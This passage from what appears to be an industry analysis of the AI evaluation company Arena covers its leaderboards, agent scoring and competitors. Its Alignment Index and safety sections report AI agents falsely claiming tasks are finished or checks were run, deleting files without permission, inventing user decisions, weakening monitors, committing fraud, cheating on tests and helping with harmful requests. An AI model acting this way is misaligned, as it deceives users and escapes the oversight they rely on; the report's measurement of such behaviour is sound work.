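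Even before labs paid for evaluations, Arena had a reason to keep the largest ones happy, because it needed their models to attract visitors and relied partly on donated access to them. Payment strengthens that reason and could help customers in several ways, even if nobody changes a vote.

Larger tests can help a lab choose the best version of its model. Suppose a lab has ten versions whose true Arena scores differ with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it tests each with 1,000 votes and releases the winner, the model will on average be about 10 points better than a version picked at random. With 10,000 votes each, the lab chooses more accurately and the gain rises to more than 14 points. This gain is in the model's true score, so it doesn't fade as new votes arrive, as a lucky result would. The 90,000 extra votes add only about four points, but that could decide first place when the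 leaders are nearly level.

Customers may also use the detailed results and feedback samples they buy to learn more about what voters want. A lab could then raise its score by making its models more useful, or just by making their answers more appealing to Arena's users.

Arena also makes many decisions that can change a model's ranking, such as how to adjust for style and how often to show each model. It publishes its main changes and the code, which makes crude favoritism difficult. But a large customer could argue privately for a change that happened to help its models, and outsiders would see only the result. There is no evidence that this has happened. Sacra expects Arena to separate its paid work more clearly from the leaderboard and to release data that outsiders can audit.

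Critics have kept questioning the rankings since Arena announced its $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026, but they have not shown that payment affects the rankings. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) repeats the 2025 findings about private tests and unequal data, and concludes that the votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) argues that even an impartial leaderboard can be manipulated if it uses the Bradley-Terry model. It describes two new attacks, in which someone submits carefully chosen prompts or models to influence the ranking. Neither the reliance on persuasiveness nor the vulnerability to manipulation depends on labs paying Arena.

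Arena could let an independent auditor examine the effect of payment without publishing its contracts. The auditor would need to know when each lab became a customer, how many versions it tested before each launch, how many votes it bought and how much data it received. The auditor could then check whether each lab's Arena scores rose more than its results on unrelated tests after it began to pay. A larger rise would not prove favoritism, since customers might improve faster for other reasons, but it would help the auditor decide which labs' results to examine further.

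Outsiders could already attempt a narrower check using the leaderboard's history. If private testing produces lucky scores, models that labs tested privately should lose points against their rivals in the weeks after launch, while other models should not. Outsiders would struggle to tell which models were tested privately, but Arena could solve that by publishing the number of private tests behind each release.

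## How Arena scores agents at work

In Arena's votes, people compare answers they can usually read in a few minutes, but an agent may work for an hour and produce a folder of files. On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Mode, in which people give an agent a whole task, and a leaderboard called Agent Arena. The leaderboard ranks models using people's reactions during real work and records of what the agents did, without asking users to compare two answers.

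### Why Arena did not use battles

An agent in Agent Mode can search the web, write files, generate images and run commands through bash, a program for controlling a computer with typed instructions. The commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the user's computer. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* suggests building a small-business website or planning a product launch from a single prompt. Since August, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, users have also been able to connect code stored on GitHub, so an agent can propose changes to an existing project.

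Work like this would be hard to run as a battle. In one session that Arena described, a Russian-speaking user had an agent debug the control system of a simulated underwater vehicle over 162 turns and 494 tool calls. In a battle, the user would have had to supervise two agents through all of this. The agents would have made different mistakes and needed different corrections, so they would soon have been working on different versions of the task.

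Arena's explanation is that agents' tasks have become more varied and more complex. It still uses votes where they fit. Since October, Arena has sometimes shown Agent Mode users two images and asked which they prefer.

Arena also published a week of data with the new leaderboard. Users gave agents 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, and the agents called tools about 2 million times, including 936,000 bash commands, 550,000 file writes and 276,000 web searches. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, and debugging made up another 8.9%. Research, planning, and work with images or video each made up 10–11%. About a quarter of sessions used no tools, and 7% of tasks were small talk, so the ranking partly reflects ordinary chat.

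In 59% of opening messages, users either asked for a finished piece of work or let the agent run on its own. After the first reply, 50% took back some control and 22% handed over more. Arena can learn from these corrections which parts of the work a user was unhappy with.

### Five signals, later four

Arena calls each thing it measures a signal. The June leaderboard averaged five of them.

Arena based confirmed success on buttons that let users approve or disapprove of the work after each turn. Only the last click on a task counted. For praise versus complaint, a task was a success if users wrote more comments such as "looks great" than comments such as "this is broken". Steerability measured whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. The correction failed if the user rejected the fix or gave up.

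The other two signals came from the agent's tools. Bash recovery counted how many more commands an agent needed after causing an error before one worked, with an extra penalty for giving up. Tool hallucination recorded whether the agent called a tool that did not exist, for example by inventing a name or garbling a real one.

Two of these definitions had a flaw, which Arena explained when it changed them: they covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would score 80% on steerability, while one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it would score zero. Since 30 September, Arena has judged every response it can, so an agent gets credit for needing no correction. Repeated corrections still count more heavily than a mistake the agent fixes at once.

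On 12 October, Arena replaced Bash recovery with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command. It also switched from simple rules to an AI judge for spotting failures. The rules counted some correct tests and empty search results as errors, and missed errors inside chains of commands. They also treated any working command after a failure as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the original problem.

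On 18 November, Arena announced another update and a new name for the ranking, the Agent Arena Index. Arena's help page from that day lists four signals.

| Signal in June 2026 | Signal in November 2026 | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Task Completion | users' clicks |
| Praise against complaint | Praise against complaint | users' messages |
| Steerability | Steerability, now judged over all responses | users' messages |
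| Bash recovery | Bash Reliability, now failures per command | records of commands |
| Tool hallucination | no longer in the headline score | records of tool calls |

The help page still partly describes the old versions of steerability and Bash Reliability. The changelog is probably the better guide, since it explains each change in detail.

Each signal has equal weight, so dropping tool hallucination raised the share of the score that depends on users' reactions from 60% to 75%. This brings back some of the weaknesses of votes, because a user may approve a spreadsheet without noticing a wrong formula. A user who hasn't opened the file yet may also approve the work of an agent that wrongly says it has finished.

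In June, Arena reported each model's net improvement over an average model, as a percentage. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), one of several new rankings for particular kinds of agent work, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 1,487 and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 1,380. These scores resemble those from battles but come from different data, so a 107-point lead doesn't necessarily mean winning 65% of comparisons.

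That ranking covers more than a million sessions and 69 models, with each effort setting counted as a separate model. Fable led overall by a large margin but came second on Task Completion, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its lead must come from the other signals. It was also expensive, with a median cost of $33.11 per task, and its median time was one hour. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,291 at $2.17 and 17 minutes per task.

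Arena calculates these costs from real sessions. That is more useful than comparing list prices, because a model with a low price per token can still cost more if it takes extra steps or needs more corrections.

### How Arena estimates a model's effect

When someone starts a session in Agent Mode, Arena picks the model at random and normally keeps it for the whole session. It does not reveal the model's name, even after the user gives feedback. Arena then compares how sessions went with each model. It calls the method causal tracing because random assignment lets it estimate how much the choice of model affected the outcome.

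For each signal, a model's effect is its average outcome minus the average for a baseline mix of models. Arena usually gives every model an equal share of this mix. If models A, B and C succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of sessions, the baseline is 50%, and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Arena then averages each model's effects across the signals. A model that is 10 points better than the baseline on one of four signals and matches it on the other three gets +2.5 points.

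The calculation has to allow for the fact that Arena may draw some models more often than others. The full estimate for a model m is:

effect of m = (sum of w × Y over m's sessions) / (sum of w over m's sessions) − (sum of w × Y over all sessions) / (sum of w over all sessions)

Y is the outcome of a session, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The weight w is q/p, where q is the model's share of the baseline mix and p is the probability that Arena draws that model for that session. Sessions with a model that Arena rarely draws therefore get more weight.

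If Arena ran 800 sessions with A and 100 each with B and C, the plain average would be 57%, because most sessions used A, the strongest model. A would seem only 3 points better than average. The weights give each model a third of the total, which brings the baseline back to 50% and A's effect back to +10 points.

The weights matter even more if the probabilities of drawing each model change over time. Suppose A and B are equally good, and both succeed in 60% of sessions one week and 40% the next, when users bring harder tasks. Each week has 1,000 sessions. If Arena draws A for 80% of them in the first week and 20% in the second, and B for the rest, A succeeds in 56% of its sessions overall and B in 44%. With the weights, both average 50%.

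The score of a model that joins in the second week is harder to correct. If the model is as good as A and B, it will average 40% because it missed the easier tasks of the first week, and reweighting its own sessions can't make up for that. Arena gives more weight to recent sessions for every model, which reduces this error but does not remove it if the tasks are still changing.

The same formula could work for other parts of an agent. The June leaderboard varied only the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call. Arena plans to randomize parts of the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), including the tools and the standing instructions. The weight would then be the product of one q/p ratio for each part.

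A model may do better or worse in another company's harness. Arena's HarnessTax study tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding and found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar. A company choosing an agent for its programmers should test the model and harness together before relying on a model's rank.

### What random assignment can and can't secure

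Agent Arena assigns models at random, so each gets a similar mix of users and tasks, apart from differences over time. If programmers chose the models themselves, they might use an expensive one for difficult repairs and a cheap one for small edits, and the expensive model could fail more often even if it were better. Agent Arena also hides the model's name, as in battles, so that its reputation doesn't affect the result.

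However, the users who give feedback are not a random sample. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of sessions. Half of the first agent's users click a feedback button, whether the work succeeded or failed, so its measured success rate is 60%. Half of the second agent's satisfied users also click, but only 20% of its dissatisfied users do, and the rest just leave. Its measured rate is 79%, because its failures are less likely to be recorded than its successes.

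This could happen if one agent fails immediately while another fails slowly enough for users to become invested in the task. People can also abandon a poor session and start a new one, where Arena may give them a different model. The other signals help, since an agent can make a bash error even if the user never clicks. Arena could show how serious the problem is by publishing the share of each model's sessions that receive a click.

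According to its help page, Arena may switch models during a session if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps users, but it could hide a weak model's failures or give it credit for another model's work. Arena does not explain on the page which model it credits with the outcome.

A model's score also changes when other models are added or removed. If model D joins the three models from the earlier example and succeeds 70% of the time, the baseline rises from 50% to 55%, and each of the original three loses five points.

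| Model | Success rate | Effect before D joins | Effect after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | +10 | +5 |
| B | 50% | 0 | −5 |
| C | 40% | −10 | −15 |
| D | 70% | not yet listed | +15 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its high effort setting, led the first leaderboard of 18 entries with a score of +10.7%. On 13 August, its score was +7.73% on a leaderboard of 49 models (Arena, 2026). The drop alone isn't enough to tell whether the model got worse, because stronger rivals had arrived and the tasks may have changed.

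Very weak models can also move the baseline. Grok 4.3 scored −25.1% in June, far below any other model, and leaving it out would have lowered every other model's score by about 1.5 points. The gap between two models is usually more informative than either score, since adding another model moves both scores by the same amount.

Confirming a small gap between models still takes a lot of data. In June, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 1.2 points. For a yes-or-no signal with a success rate near 50%, each model would need about 13,000 rated sessions to bring the 95% margin of error on the gap down to 1.2 points. Averaging several signals lowers that number, but less than if the signals were independent, because a user who praises the work will often approve it too.

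### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, the day it announced its Series B, Arena previewed the Alignment Index, which ranks agents by how often they misbehave. The index covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. It measures three kinds of failure, and Arena defines each by comparing what an agent did or claimed with the record of the session.

An unauthorized action, such as deleting files without permission, goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. False attribution means crediting the user with something the evidence contradicts, such as having approved a plan. Deceptive completion means saying a task is finished when it is not. Arena also found agents claiming to have performed checks they never ran.

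An AI judge applied written rubrics to the sessions, with human review. By Arena's count, deceptive completion occurred in about 10% of sessions on average and in 48% of code debugging sessions. Unauthorized actions stayed below 7% in every task category.

If debugging made up about 9% of sessions, as it did of tasks in June, it would account for more than four of the ten percentage points, and the average for everything else would be around 6%. A programmer who looked only at the overall score could therefore miss the failure that matters most to them.

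Debugging probably encourages false reports because the user wants one clear result, a working program, and the agent can claim success without running the program. But false reports are also easier to detect in debugging. If a test still fails after the agent says it has fixed the bug, the judge can see both in the record. There is no similar test for whether an agent finished thinking about a marketing plan, so the gap between 48% and the rates for other tasks may partly reflect how easily the judge could check the agent's claims.

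In Arena's June data, agents given an opening request with several explicit parts covered all of them 58% of the time and left one incomplete 34% of the time. In the other 8% of cases, they silently dropped a part, which Arena called bluffing. Bluffing covers a narrower situation than deceptive completion, so the two are only roughly comparable, but both suggest that users should not rely on an agent's closing summary.

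Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models on the October index. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena reported that newer generations generally did better than older ones. The rankings are not evidence that Arena favored OpenAI, one of its customers, because random assignment did not give OpenAI's models easier users or tasks.

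The judge is a more likely source of error than the number of sessions. With 90,000 sessions spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300, enough to measure a 10% failure rate to within about one percentage point. A larger sample does not lower the judge's error rate. If 2% of sessions contained an unauthorized action and the judge wrongly flagged 2% of the others, about half of its flags would be wrong. Human reviewers can correct many of these mistakes if they see enough of the flagged sessions.

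The judge may also score some models more leniently than others. Arena found that AI judges favor their own answers when comparing responses by preference. Judging whether a file was deleted is less subjective, but deciding whether the user had implicitly allowed the deletion may require considerable interpretation. Arena could test for this bias by having judges from several labs score the same sessions.

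### Why a study of coding sessions found a lower rate

In 2026, other researchers looked for similar behavior in 8,600 coding sessions from their own records and SWE-chat, a public dataset of people working with coding agents. They counted an agent as overselling when it made its work seem better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supported, and found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. They also found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakened a review process without permission, in 1.9%.

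At first, 1.8% seems hard to reconcile with Arena's 10%, let alone 48%. The difference in tasks makes the gap harder to explain, because a dataset of coding sessions should contain more false reports than Arena's broader mix of work.

Most of the difference probably comes from the word "severe". SWE-chat counted a case as severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case, an agent's question tool broke and returned sixteen empty answers, and each time the agent invented a choice and saved it as the user's decision. In another case, an agent added a link to a web page and listed the link as "verified working", although it could not see the page. This was overselling but not severe, since the user could check the page at a glance.

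The researchers also made it harder for a case to remain in the severe group. Claude Opus 5 judged each session first. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the strongest argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and decided whether to overturn the finding. This should remove many false alarms, though it may also remove some real cases that were hard to prove.

If Arena's 10% and the 1.8% came from the same kinds of sessions, about one false report in six would have to be severe. If the right comparison is Arena's 48% for debugging, the share would be about one in 27. Neither ratio is implausible, so the two studies need not contradict each other. They also used different agents, users and rubrics, and no one has run both rubrics on the same sessions to measure how much each difference matters.

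The SWE-chat rate gives a better idea of how often an agent does something a user would consider serious, since Arena's failure rates combine trivial false claims with dangerous ones. Arena's ranking is much better for comparing models because it uses random assignment. Each model in the SWE-chat study worked on its own non-random set of tasks, and the researchers warned against using their results to compare models. A severity grade for each failure would make Arena's index more useful to anyone deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

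### What the index can't show about safety

A low failure rate on Arena does not show that a model is safe to use elsewhere, because the harm an agent can do depends mostly on what it can access. Thibault Sottiaux said that GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, most often when people gave the model full access to their computer and ran it without a sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder.

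The same mistake in Arena's sandbox might lose a user an afternoon's work. Arena added its Connectors on 27 October, after it had published the index. The first 90,000 sessions therefore provide little evidence of how agents behave when they can send email or delete someone's documents.

The sample could also miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions has about a 70% chance of never appearing in 3,300. A company that runs an agent a million times a year would see that failure about 100 times.

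The index also cannot reliably distinguish a careless agent from a deceptive one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, separates ordinary errors from strategic misalignment, in which a model conceals information or exploits a loophole because doing so helps it reach a goal. An agent that misreads a failed test and one that knowingly reports it as passed may leave the same false sentence in the record. Arena's term "deceptive completion" covers both, although they need different remedies.

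Ordinary sessions also offer few strong temptations to deceive. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models in 159 situations based on American court cases, each with an opportunity to mislead someone for commercial gain but no instruction to do so. The models committed or assisted fraud in 3.0% of cases when advising a user, 14.7% when drafting a message and 21.4% when acting directly. These rates are not comparable with Arena's, because the researchers chose situations in which fraud was possible. They show that a model that behaves well in everyday work can still behave badly when dishonesty is profitable.

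*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) similarly reports that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested cheated on computer security tasks.

One advantage of Arena's approach over such tests is that its users bring real work, whereas a model that recognizes an artificial test may behave better than usual. This makes the index better evidence of everyday conduct, but a buyer also needs staged tests, which are better evidence of what a model might do under pressure.

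The Alignment Index also measures whether agents respect their users' wishes, but this doesn't show whether they refuse harmful requests. Arena began to measure that separately on 3 December, with a preview ranking of agent safety. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Arena used 180,000 real conversations to select 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet connection, and used another set of models to judge whether they had helped.

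On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small helped in 3.6% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. The models helped more often with scams (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%).

A single run understates the risk, because a user can try again. Over five attempts, the average share of requests that got help at least once rose to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash's share rose to 68.3%. If that model's runs had been independent, with the same 44.2% chance of help for every request, its share would have been about 95%. It refused almost a third of the requests every time, so some of its limits were fairly consistent.

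A model's first action strongly predicted whether it would go on to help. Models helped in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with text. In 29.5% of cases, a model used a tool before eventually refusing. A judge that read only the final message would miss those actions, which may matter a great deal outside a sandbox. Arena plans to test closed models the same way, but the preview does not include GPT, Claude or Gemini.

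## Who competes for the same money

Arena's agent rankings brought it closer to much larger companies that pay professionals to judge and correct AI models' work. Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, The Next Web reported.

### Paid experts and unpaid voters

Labs spend that money on post-training, which turns a model that can only continue a text into one that follows instructions and finishes tasks. They need human judgement both to train the model and to test it, and one piece of expert work can serve both purposes. In an example from Briefly's *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*, a software engineer checks a model's code for security flaws and then writes a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. The lab can use the rubric to grade many later answers.

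Mercor hires lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals for this work, and in late 2025 it paid them an average of $95 an hour. Its network has more than five million experts, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive (Foody, 2026). Handshake, which began as a job site for students, draws on its 30 million users. According to 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), Handshake finds people who have done a particular job, such as petroleum engineering, and recreates their files, software and tools so an agent can practice the job.

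Arena gives its voters free access to models but no money. If a professional on $95 an hour took five minutes to compare two answers, the comparison would cost about $8 in pay alone. Arena's revenue in June was roughly $1.20 per vote, assuming its users still held 60 million conversations a month and voted once in every eight or nine. But an expert has known qualifications and can explain the verdict, which gives a lab more to train on than a bare vote. Arena's voters, however, ask their own questions, so they can tell whether an answer was useful to them.

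The two kinds of judgement are therefore only partial substitutes. An agent won't learn to interpret oil-well data from public votes, and a panel of petroleum engineers would be a poor guide to which chatbot most people like. Arena and Mercor compete more directly when a lab wants to test a model before release, or when a business wants to choose an agent. Mercor is pursuing those businesses, and raised $750 million in November 2026 partly to build evaluations based on each customer's own work, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

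### How the companies compare in size

Foody said in July that Mercor's annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, reported nearly $1 billion for Handshake's AI business. Surge had passed $1 billion a year in revenue without outside investment and was said to be profitable, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Scale was aiming for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). The table also includes Design Arena, a smaller voting site for websites, images and other creative work.

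| Company | Revenue | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | over $2 billion, annualized | June 2026 | company statement, reported by Riley |
| Surge AI | over $1 billion a year | by July 2025 | press report, SiliconANGLE |
| Scale AI | over $1 billion | 2026 | target, not a result, reported by Faisal |
| Handshake, AI training only | nearly $1 billion, annualized | April 2026 | press report, Hornstein and Weinberg |
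| Arena | $100 million, annualized | June 2026 | company statement |
| Design Arena | $60 million, annualized | July 2026 | estimate by Sacra |

Later figures for some of these companies are less reliable. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October 2026.

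Mercor also shows how far a run rate can differ from money earned. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which cites The Information's account of a financial document. Doubling that gives about $1.2 billion a year, well below the $2 billion run rate based on June alone.

Much of this revenue also goes straight to the experts. Mercor pays its contractors about two thirds of its revenue, and its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At the June run rate, that margin leaves about $660 million a year. This is less than seven times Arena's revenue, whereas Mercor's total revenue is 20 times Arena's. The gap in gross profit is wider than that, because Arena has to pay for the models' answers out of its $100 million. Handshake pays out 60–70% of its revenue and keeps roughly $300 million.

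The same costs help explain why investors paid more for each dollar of Arena's revenue. Mercor's $20 billion valuation is about 10 times its June run rate, compared with as much as 31 times for Arena. But Mercor is valued at about 30 times what it keeps after direct costs, and the equivalent figure for Arena isn't public.

Ali Ansari, who runs the smaller rival Micro1, put the market for human data at $10–15 billion and expected it to reach nearly $100 billion within two years, according to aggregoctt's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. He has an obvious interest in a high estimate, but even at its lower end, Arena's run rate would be only about 1% of the market. Arena could therefore grow a great deal by taking a small share of what labs already spend on experts.

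### What Scale AI lost when Meta invested

Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in 2025 for nearly half of the company. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then reportedly cut ties with Scale. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the labs its data team serves, so some of that work may have continued or resumed.

The episode matters for Arena because labs seem to have judged a supplier by its ownership as well as the quality of its work. Arena handles unreleased models and sees how people respond to them, which is information rival labs would want. No AI lab is among its named investors. If one bought a large stake, Arena could lose customers even if the rankings were unaffected.

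Scale has since turned to building AI systems for large companies and governments. In July 2026 it expected this business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026). In December it cut dozens of jobs from the team that refines and evaluates models for the leading labs.

### Why Yupp closed

Yupp had a business model much like Arena's. It let people compare answers from hundreds of models for free, and sold labs evaluations based on users' feedback. It opened to the public in June 2025 and raised $33 million in a round led by Chris Dixon of the investment firm a16z crypto. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs, but announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

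In TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*, Yupp.ai's founders say that "we didn't reach a strong enough product-market fit", meaning that too few customers wanted the product enough to sustain it. They partly blame the rapid improvement of AI models. AIChief adds that labs mostly want feedback from specialists and are preparing for agents to do much of what people now do online.

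The explanation from Yupp's founders seems incomplete, because Arena faced the same improving models and the same demand for specialists, yet its annualized revenue more than tripled between December and June. Arena did have a large head start, with more than 3 million monthly users when it began selling evaluations, while Yupp had 1.3 million users in total over its lifetime. Arena also had more money, with a seed round about three times the size of all Yupp's funding.

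Unlike Arena, Yupp gave users credits for their feedback, according to Telecomlive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*. The credits could have encouraged careless feedback, but no public evidence shows that they did.

A late start and a small budget can't fully explain what happened to Yupp either. Design Arena opened a month after Yupp, in July 2025, with eight models and about 3,000 users. According to Sacra, it signed its first major lab soon after it began approaching businesses that September. Its only disclosed funding is a $7.9 million seed round announced in August 2026. The most plausible explanation is what each site measured. Design Arena specialized in visual work, while Yupp offered labs general preferences that they could already get from Arena, along with a much better-known ranking.

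### Arena's direct competitors

Arena has at least one direct competitor, Design Arena, although The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that Yupp's closure had left it with none.

A Design Arena user asks for something like a website, logo, game or video. Four randomly chosen, unnamed models each produce a version, and the user ranks the versions by comparing them in pairs. Like Arena, Design Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these comparisons into scores. It also sells private evaluations and preference data to labs, so it has the same conflict of interest as Arena.

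Design Arena treats a model's score as reliable after about 200 comparisons. For evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the score's 95% interval would still be about 48 points either way, which is precise enough to spot a very weak model but not to rank several good ones. Arena's competing web development leaderboard had about 492,000 votes on 106 models by mid-2026, or more than 9,000 appearances per model on average.

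Sacra's $60 million estimate of Design Arena's revenue could be well off. If it is roughly right, a company with about ten employees was earning more than half as much as Arena from a narrower set of tasks. It would also mean that labs buy from more than one voting site, so a competitor's sale does not always take business from Arena. But Design Arena seems to depend on a handful of labs, and losing one or two could sharply reduce its revenue.

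Scale had also entered this market before Yupp closed. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on votes from people in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Like Arena's voters, they were unpaid and got free access to leading models. Scale planned to publish separate rankings by voters' region, profession and age. A hospital could then see which models doctors prefer, something it can't learn from Arena's medical category. It isn't clear whether Scale still runs SEAL Showdown, and the company's turn towards business software makes it less likely to seriously challenge Arena.

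### Testers that rely less on crowds

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes models' benchmark results, cost and speed. It also runs voting arenas for images. Sacra reports that the company sells a product called Optima to businesses. If most of its income comes from companies choosing models, it has less reason than Arena to please labs, but it is unclear how much comes from each group.

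Artificial Analysis has to update its fixed tests as models improve, and was on version 5 by October 2026. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that labs know far more about raising scores than anyone knows about creating meaningful benchmarks for the best models. Arena's fresh prompts give it a lasting advantage over fixed tests.

Mercor also publishes leaderboards, under the name APEX, for areas such as accounting and software engineering. Its conflict of interest may be worse than Arena's, because Mercor can show that a model is bad at accounting and then sell the lab expert data to improve it. That service could be useful, but there is reason to be wary of a benchmark whose owner also sells the means of doing well on it. Labs and other model developers supplied 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026.

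### What could shrink Arena's market

Labs could do more testing on their own users. A lab with a popular chatbot can show some users two answers and record which they choose, or give different users different versions and compare how many come back. Sacra notes that design companies such as Adobe, Canva and Figma can already see which AI outputs their customers publish, edit or throw away. Publishing an output is probably a stronger sign of approval than clicking a button to vote for it.

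This kind of testing can also require fewer votes. A lab that showed its own users answers from two unreleased versions side by side could detect a 10-point difference with about 4,600 votes, rather than the 18,600 needed on Arena, where the two versions are never compared directly.

But a lab's own users chose its product and may already like its style. Showing them an early version could annoy paying customers, and a lab would find it hard to include its rivals' models. So Arena is most useful to labs that have few users or want to compare themselves with competitors. The largest labs can probably afford to buy the most evaluation, but they need Arena's audience least.

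The other threat is automated judges, which a lab can run on every new version of a model within hours and at little cost. Handshake is developing automated graders, including one called Gandalf, even though they could reduce demand for its own experts. These judges should work best when an expert has written a precise rubric. They are less convincing on matters of taste, where they often disagree with Arena's voters.

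Labs would still need people to check automated judges, but perhaps far fewer people. A lab might use an automated judge to reject 18 of 20 versions and pay for human votes only on the last two. Since Arena charges by volume, its revenue from that lab could fall even if the lab trusted Arena's votes as much as before.

So far there is little sign that labs want less human judgement overall. Faisal reports that the largest labs are doing more data work themselves, but Scale's troubles are weak evidence for this, because Meta's investment had already driven customers away. Mercor's estimated growth from $2 billion to $3 billion between June and October suggests that demand for outside work is still rising. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, argues that each new generation of models needs harder tasks, so teaching a model one skill does not end the demand for human work. His argument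 is stronger for specialists than for the members of the public who use Arena, who may struggle to judge the hardest work.

Labs would find it harder to replace an outside company's public ranking, because they can't credibly rank themselves. But Arena gives its ranking away, so it would still have to sell enough private testing to pay for it.
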